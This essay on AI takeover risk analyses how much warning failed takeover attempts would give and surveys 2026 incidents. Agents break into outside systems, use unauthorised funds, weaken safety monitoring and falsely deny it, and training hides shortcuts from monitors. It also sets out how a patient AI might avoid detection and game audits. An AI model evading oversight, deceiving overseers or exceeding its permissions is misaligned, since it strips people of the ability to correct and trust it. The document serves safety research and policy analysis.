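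The average number of failures also depends on how good the odds must be before an AI will act. Systems that act at a 1 per cent chance of success fail 99 times on average before one succeeds. Systems that wait for a 50 per cent chance fail once on average, and those that wait for a 90 per cent chance usually succeed on the first attempt.

Failures may be correlated. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that developers' defences share a weakness that lets half of all attempts succeed, and an 80 per cent chance that no attempt can succeed. Any one attempt still has a 10 per cent chance of success. But if the weakness exists, people can expect on average just one failure before a takeover, with an even chance of none. Failures can accumulate for years without any real danger if the defences are sound. After nine failures in a row, the chance that the weakness exists falls to about 0.05 per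 cent, provided that later attempts are no better than earlier ones.

Later attempts may well be better, because an AI could read about earlier failures, or developers could train away only the clumsy methods. Suppose the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance stays the same, the expected number of failures before a success is 9. If each failure raises the next attempt's chance by ten percentage points, that number falls to 2.7. But developers also learn from failures. If each failure enables them to halve the next attempt's chance, there is only a 19 per cent chance that any attempt ever succeeds, and the first attempt accounts for more than half of that.

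All this assumes that people learn of each failure before the next attempt. If ten copies of an AI act at the same moment, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and any failures come too late to help. If attempts come one at a time but people learn of each failure only after three more attempts, there is a 34 per cent chance that one succeeds before they know of any failure.

### Why better judgement means less warning

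In an earlier example, an AI with nothing to gain by waiting acted when its chance of success was above one in six. Suppose many such systems each estimate their own chance with some error. The table shows the share that would act at increasing values of the true chance, for two typical sizes of error.

| True chance of success | Share that act if estimates are typically off by 5 points | Share that act if estimates are typically off by 1 point |
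|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Practically none |
| 10% | 9% | Practically none |
| 15% | 37% | 5% |
| 20% | 75% | Practically all |

Systems that are bad at judging their chances of success start making failed attempts while the danger is still small. Those with good judgement give almost no warning until their chances are close to the level at which acting is worthwhile, and then nearly all of them act. The systems that people catch early therefore have unusually bad judgement, and may be a poor guide to how the careful ones would behave.

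### Whether dangerous tendencies would show early

On one view, people will see misaligned tendencies long before these become catastrophic. A takeover would require a tendency to resist correction and pursue hidden aims, as well as several abilities, such as hacking, that models will probably acquire at different stages. Developers release a long series of models, each slightly more capable and autonomous than the last, so an untested AI never suddenly gains its first chance to do harm. If training fails to remove the bad tendencies, they should change gradually between generations and appear first in lesser misconduct. To show no sign of them, a model would have to want nothing less than world takeover, care about a later model's success as if it were its own, and stay hidden for several generations. People who hold this view find that combination implausible. In effect, they doubt that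 an AI's payoff has a sharp threshold below which gains are worthless.

A related argument is that a series of worsening incidents would stop deployment, because developers and governments want to survive. Continuing to deploy AI after such incidents would be like the United States and the Soviet Union using nuclear weapons in every war where doing so offered a brief advantage. Both countries came to fear nuclear war, and the many near misses that ended without one suggest strong pressure to avoid the worst outcome.

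Critics reply that an AI capable of taking over would not reveal itself early, since that would be an obvious blunder. Today's systems do make such blunders, but they are not the systems that worry critics most. How much warning people get therefore depends largely on whether models learn to hide their aims before they can take over. Suppose models advance one step on a scale of ability every six months, can hide their aims reliably from step 4, and could take over from step 8. People would catch schemers up to step 3, then see two years of apparently good behaviour, which developers might credit to their own training. If models could hide their aims reliably only from step 9, incidents would continue until models were able to take over.

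The earlier table raises another difficulty for the first view. In it, the good judges change their conduct abruptly, even though their odds improve smoothly and their goals never change. So a gradual change in tendencies or abilities doesn't guarantee a gradual change in conduct.

Both sides broadly agree that researchers can study scheming in existing models. The critics expect this to be hard in the time available, because schemers try to avoid detection, few companies can afford to build many different capable models, and AI-driven research may leave little time between the first clear evidence and the danger. The more optimistic side concedes that the research might only show the problem is getting worse and nobody has a good solution.

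People can also come to see incidents as normal. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often agents' misconduct does serious harm, then sees nine cases that do no serious harm. A standard rule of probability puts the chance that the next case is serious at one in eleven. That estimate is sensible if the next case resembles the first nine, but not if agents have become much more capable.

Correcting the cases that people notice can make the remaining ones harder to see. Suppose an AI commits 50 blatant offences, of which overseers notice 90 per cent, and 50 subtle ones, of which they notice 10 per cent. They see 50 offences in all and train the AI against them, which removes nine-tenths of the blatant offences and a tenth of the subtle ones. That leaves 5 blatant offences and 45 subtle ones, of which overseers would notice about 9 in total. Visible misconduct has fallen by 82 per cent, but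 actual misconduct has fallen by only half. If overseers instead saw a random tenth of all misconduct, they would miss most of it but could still tell fairly accurately whether it was growing or shrinking.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed an unusual number of cases in which their agents broke rules outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then set up a public page for such cases. It released the first six reports under its new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

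The table lists some of the year's cases. The first three come from Forlini's October article. The fourth comes from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the fifth from ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The last two come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

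| Incident | Evidence about motive |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission | Its written reasoning repeatedly questioned whether this was "ethical", but it went on with the task |
| An OpenAI model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | The payment served its task, and it reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" |
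| An OpenAI model that graded other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings | It may have wanted a good result for itself, or had some other aim |
| An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | The breach alone can't distinguish persistence at a task from a wish for the data |
| Two OpenAI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring | They took routine instructions as permission, but one then falsely denied what it had done |
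| Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents | Testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 test runs | Testers had given it a hacking challenge and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking |

Most of these cases look like agents pursuing an assigned task too hard. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suggests that training may have encouraged this. When an automated grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the result, which makes similar cheating more likely. The hospital-data case fits this explanation, since its automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour as a problem.

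The monitoring cases are more worrying. Weakening oversight and then lying about it is roughly what one would expect from an AI preparing for a later betrayal. But a patient AI would have good reason to avoid such a detectable act, and an agent that saw the monitoring as an obstacle to its work might also weaken it and lie. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, and also that it had no satisfying explanation.

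Many ambiguous cases can add up to only weak evidence of an AI's motive. Suppose an AI with hostile long-term aims were 10 per cent more likely to produce each of OpenAI's 19 cases than one that was merely too persistent. If the cases were independent, together they would multiply the odds of hostile aims by 1.1¹⁹, or about 6, and raise a probability of 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. If they all result from graders that rewarded persistence, they are closer to a single piece of evidence. If both kinds of AI would produce such cases equally often, no number of them would help tell the two apart.

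Anthropic's account of its incidents shows how readily people can disagree about the same evidence. According to a criticism discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote to Congress that a misconfigured test explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from this claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems but not fully why they behaved as they did there, although a model that believed its testers would have thought no real victim existed.

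People also learned of many incidents late. In October, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September. By the time it disclosed the cryptocurrency payment, it had replaced the model family responsible with a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI agent also breached the Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

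Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, it found a fourth in a set of tests with internet access that the first search had missed. That incident dated from January, before the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from agents inside Anthropic and three other companies. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that there weren't many more break-ins of this kind, but a search for signs of internet access would not find an agent that did subtly bad work.

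### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI says it has strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests of Mythos 5, has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

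In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announcing that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026).

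The U.S. Senate held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September, where METR's president testified about the incidents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

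The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. But some lawyers think an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

This record gives both sides of the dispute some evidence. Incidents that did fairly little damage led to new controls, slower training and official scrutiny within a few months, which is more than a strict theory of normalisation would predict. But neither company stopped deploying its agents, and no government made them stop. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct effects as minor. Because these incidents were mild, they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a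 serious one.

Several of the fixes also make future incident counts harder to interpret. An agent without internet access can't break into an outside system, whatever its goals. If agents break into fewer systems during testing in 2027, the reason may be the new barriers rather than better motives.

### When training hides the evidence

Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the UK institute's tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether its successors improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested.

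The two explanations can produce the same test results. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of runs. Suppose a successor had the same tendency but recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those. It would misbehave in about 2 per cent of tests but in 21 per cent of comparable real situations, if it never mistook real work for a test. Cotra has a similar worry about the alignment scores companies publish, because training may have taught models to do well on the benchmarks and little else.

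Google has published a clear example of correction that removed the evidence of misconduct but left the misconduct in place. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
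|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that usually accompany shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and 64 of every 100 at the end. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26 per cent, in line with the signs in its solutions, an overseer who counted only the ones it mentioned would see a drop from 89 to 80 while the true number rose from 100 to 126. In a similar run where the graders couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention them less often.

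The run was small, and Google did not use it for any model it released, but the result fits an earlier OpenAI study described in Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. When developers penalised o3-mini for expressing an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped admitting it. In both cases, training may have made certain words rarer without making the cheating less rewarding, so the model need not have decided to hide anything. Overseers lose the same evidence whether or not it did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's run as an example of why the company avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

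### Whether monitoring would detect a higher risk

The dispute over early warning also affects how companies judge their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Part of the argument is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in current ones, which assumes some continuity between generations. The report acknowledges that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

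METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

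The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to the company's comments. If they are right, the low risk estimate should not be applied to much more capable models, even if monitoring finds nothing new.

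METR had far more access when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the danger that AI systems could greatly speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

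## Gradual exploitation by an AI compared with structural disempowerment

METR reviews whether an AI system might have dangerous aims that its developer has missed. But people could also lose influence because institutions come to rely on AI, even if no AI has such aims. This is called structural disempowerment. For example, a government might hand more and more of its work to software because software is cheaper, until no official understands the work well enough to change it. From outside, this can look much like an AI gradually exploiting trust, because in both cases reliance on AI grows steadily with few warnings.

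### Speed and intention

Accounts of AI risk often do not separate the question of whether people lose control suddenly or gradually from the question of whether an AI intends it. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | An AI intends it | No AI intends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | An AI behaves well for years, then escapes its developer's control and disables its overseers' systems | Power grids and markets rely on AI systems with a shared fault, and one shock makes them all fail together |
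| Gradual | An AI slants its advice slightly to gain influence, and noise in the results hides the cheating | Firms and governments replace people with cheaper AI systems and lose their reasons to serve people's interests |

The columns classify cases only by what the AI intends, so if a politician used obedient AI systems to seize power, the case would belong in the right-hand column even though a person had plotted it.

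Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* covers both gradual and sudden loss of control. In its first part, organisations use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force can learn by trial and error to reduce *reported* crime, whether by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. People notice and correct the early distortions. Later ones are too complex to correct unaided, so people rely on AI systems that also pursue something measurable. People do get richer for a while, and they may never agree that things have gone wrong.

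The second part is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Like Carlsmith's schemers, they would do well in training and look harmless at first. Once people depended on automation too heavily to recover from many systems failing together, the AI systems would stop cooperating, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In this scenario, gradual gains lead to a sudden betrayal. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

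Christiano sees no sharp distinction between an AI whose target has stopped matching what people want and an AI that isn't pursuing the target at all. The two columns of the table therefore overlap. The rows also overlap, because slow causes can have a sudden effect.

### Slow damage with a sudden end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

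Kasirzadeh's example of the accumulative kind is set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and hackers use household devices as weapons. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A more resilient society might have survived the same attack.

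A simple calculation shows how gradual change can have such an abrupt result. Suppose each failure of an automated system causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads, on average, to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

failures, as long as R is below 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Above 1, a single failure can spread through the whole system. If systems come to depend on one another at a steady pace, people may see little change for years and then a great deal at once.

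One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think that people could never recover.

The accumulative hypothesis differs from structural disempowerment. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes plenty of deliberate harm, by criminals and governments among others, and ends in obvious disaster. In structural disempowerment, people might stay rich and safe for a long time while losing their say in what happens.

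### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues gave the best-known account of this process in 2025 and called it "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as an erosion of human influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI systems overtake human experts in many connected fields. In this account, institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change becomes effectively irreversible.

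The argument starts with why institutions serve people now. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that more or less consents to their rule. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that democracy spread largely because countries that educated and empowered their citizens built stronger armies and economies.

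Suppose that every $1 a government spends on its citizens' health and education brings in $1.50 of extra tax. If AI takes over a share a of the work and the extra tax falls in proportion, the government gets back

1.5 × (1 − a).

Once AI does more than a third of the work, the spending costs the government more than it brings in. Voters can insist that the spending continue, and officials may want it to, but the government no longer has a financial reason to continue and may be competing with other governments that have stopped. This could happen even if every AI system involved does exactly what its operator asks.

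These losses could reinforce one another. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' work could use AI to shape their opinions, making it harder for them to organise against it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop inside institutions. Officials treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, so people get less practice at judgement and bypassing them looks even more sensible. People keep their votes and formal authority, but eventually can't contest the systems' decisions.

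People often delegate decisions without being disempowered, because they can still change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. An institution could lose its ability to take back control well before anything goes visibly wrong.

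### An adviser that cultivates reliance

Some cases are hard to place in either column. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice, which a person is always free to ignore. The person follows the advice in a share e of their decisions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round of advice,

new e = (1 − f) × e + g × (1 − e),

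where g is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and f is how quickly reliance fades. With g at 0.1 and f at 0.02, a person who starts by following the advice 10 per cent of the time follows it 63 per cent of the time after ten rounds. Their reliance eventually levels off at about 83 per cent.

The adviser gets a reward for the person's approval in each round. Cultivating reliance takes effort up front and brings reward later, so the adviser does it only if the relationship will last long enough for the later reward to outweigh the effort. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best policy is to just answer in a fifteen-round session, but to cultivate reliance in a sixteen-round one. Its goals are the same in both, so a developer who tested it only in short sessions would miss the problem.

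Checking each piece of advice may not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. Oberman finds that resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to cultivate reliance, and that an outside cap on its influence limits how much control the person can lose, though neither measure recovers what the person has already lost.

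This adviser seeks approval rather than power, and it can cultivate reliance without lying. The fault lies partly in the AI's goals, since a well-aligned adviser would not cultivate reliance to win approval. But a company might reward its assistant for winning approval because competitors' assistants are popular, and people may feel they have to use such assistants to keep up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of people using AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. Individual reliance could then contribute to structural reliance.

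### Four tests and a worked case

The remedy depends on which process is at work. If an AI is exploiting trust, developers can try to correct its goals and overseers can check its work more closely. If people are losing influence for structural reasons, more trustworthy AI may speed up the loss, because institutions will rely on it more. People would instead need rules that protect their income and political power, preserve some human skills, and let them reverse decisions.

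Good performance figures don't rule out gradual exploitation by an AI or structural disempowerment, and they don't show which is happening. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts gradual disempowerment as described by Kulveit and colleagues, which requires no misaligned act, with Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which can capture oversight while every measured objective looks fine.

A hypothetical government agency uses an AI system to help it buy equipment and services. In the first year, the system summarises suppliers' bids for officials. In the second, it ranks the bids, and officials nearly always accept its ranking. From the third year it awards small contracts itself, and from the sixth it awards all but the largest. By then most of the experienced buyers have retired, and the agency hasn't replaced them. Costs and complaints have fallen, but one supplier's share of the contracts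 has risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

| Test | Result that suggests exploitation by the AI | Result that suggests structural loss |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same thing happen with fully aligned systems? | Other systems choose different suppliers | Other systems choose much the same suppliers |
| Is anything concealed? | The AI's stated reasons leave out what decides its choices | The reasons are accurate, but few people read them |
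| Does behaviour change when monitoring changes? | The supplier wins less often when the AI expects an audit | The supplier wins equally often |
| Whom do the gains serve? | One consistent goal, even when conditions change | Whoever is best at competing under the current rules |

The agency has no system it knows is fully aligned, but it could ask outside experts and another developer's AI to score the old bids again under the same rules. If the supplier still wins about half the contracts, the rules probably favour it, perhaps because they reward a low price in the first year and ignore later charges. If it wins 20 per cent, the agency's own AI probably caused the increase. If it wins 35 per cent, the rules and the AI probably each account for about half of the increase.

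This test fails if the second AI has the same bias, as it might if the two developers used similar training data. "Aligned" is also ambiguous here, because an AI can apply the agency's rules faithfully even if those rules serve the public badly.

The agency could test for concealment by swapping the suppliers' names on copies of the bids. If the scores change but the AI never mentions the names in its reasons, it is leaving out something that affects its choices. The omission may not be deliberate, because training that penalises a model's written reasoning can make it stop mentioning a habit without giving the habit up. Institutions also conceal things, whether or not any AI has aims of its own. The police force in Christiano's first part, for example, hides its failures because it wants better figures. But an AI that nobody checks may have no need to conceal its exploitation.

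For the monitoring test, the agency could pick 800 contracts at random and tell the AI which half it will audit. Suppose the supplier wins 80 of the 400 contracts announced for audit and 120 of the other 400. The gap of 10 percentage points is more than three times the typical variation due to chance, so the AI is probably responding to the audit. Finding no gap would be much less informative, because a patient AI might suspect that the agency was secretly checking the other contracts too and treat them all alike.

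Finally, the agency could change its rules and see which supplier gains. If the agency started counting later charges and another supplier took the lead, the gains would seem to depend on what the competition rewards. If the AI found new reasons to prefer the same supplier, it would seem to be serving a fixed goal. But that supplier might be large enough to do well under any rules. And because money and influence are useful for almost any purpose, an AI with a consistent goal could favour different suppliers at different times.

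The tests also can't show whose goal the AI is serving. If a corrupt official had told it to favour the supplier and keep quiet, it might hide its reasons, behave better under audit and pursue one consistent goal while only following instructions. Retraining the AI would then leave the official free to give the next one the same instructions.

Structural disempowerment can make the tests impossible to run. After six years, the agency may no longer employ anyone who could score a bid independently or recognise a bad rule. It could check for this by having people handle one month's contracts without AI each year. The drill would show whether the agency could still change course, though not why the supplier had succeeded.

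### Whether aligned AI would prevent structural loss

The main objection to the structural account is that people with truly aligned AI would ask it for advice. If a new way of running a company or a country would leave them powerless, their AI would warn them and help them choose something else. Shareholders, voters and politicians all want to keep their power, so they would have good reason to listen.

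In a reply to critics, Duvenaud concedes that aligned AI might be enough to prevent disempowerment, an obvious objection that the paper did not directly address. He thinks the answer depends on whether collective-action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Local governments in an arms race might all have brilliant AI diplomats and still fail to stop it, because the diplomats might compete to be the first to commit to threats. Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, but these spend their time on advocacy while other humans build wealth, and eventually the monkeys can't afford to keep the forest.

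Suppose two rival economies start out equal. One hands every decision to AI and then grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows more slowly. The table shows that what happens to the second economy depends heavily on how much slower it grows.

| Growth with people in charge | Share of the combined economy after 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 49% | 45% |
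| 8% | 37% | 14% |

If keeping humans in control slows growth only slightly, an economy that does so remains influential for a very long time, and the two sides have time to negotiate. But if it lowers growth by two percentage points, aligned advisers could explain the problem perfectly and still be unable to offer an attractive solution. Duvenaud worries that people might then walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

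In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. Even if wages disappear, he says, people will still own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could also get honest AI advice and coordinate fairly easily. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

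Duvenaud answers the point about ownership with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits, however, that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share of the economy for ever. A small share could be plenty, since 1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold would be ten times today's total. Duvenaud expects the danger to come later, when land or energy runs short and people have to compete with machines for it.

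Davidson's argument about elites is a stronger reason to doubt that *everyone* would lose power than to doubt that most people would. Citizens whose government no longer needs them may have little influence whether a small elite or nobody is in control. Davidson agrees that markets and competition could concentrate power in this way without anyone deliberately seizing it.

He also doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long. Mostly well-meaning systems would help researchers fix the remaining faults, while systems that sabotaged the research would be exploiting trust as the reputation models describe. But Davidson suggests that moderate misalignment might last if people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, because companies would compete to sell such systems. Developers could know how to make AI truthful and still find few customers for it.

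Davidson expects people to understand structural problems better as these problems develop, and so to respond more effectively than they could today. He contrasts this with AI takeovers and coups, where it may be too late to respond once the danger is apparent. The procurement case suggests a limit to this argument, because the agency would understand its problem better in the sixth year than in the second but would have fewer people able to act on it.

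Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as the main driver of events. In their scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. Mass unemployment might lead to strikes or new laws long before governments stopped needing workers. Duvenaud expects protest, but thinks governments facing millions of unemployed activists would restrict their freedoms.

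If Jedlička is right, a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely, but the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before such systems exist. That would be a sudden break that no AI intended, and neither better alignment nor closer monitoring of AI systems would obviously prevent it.
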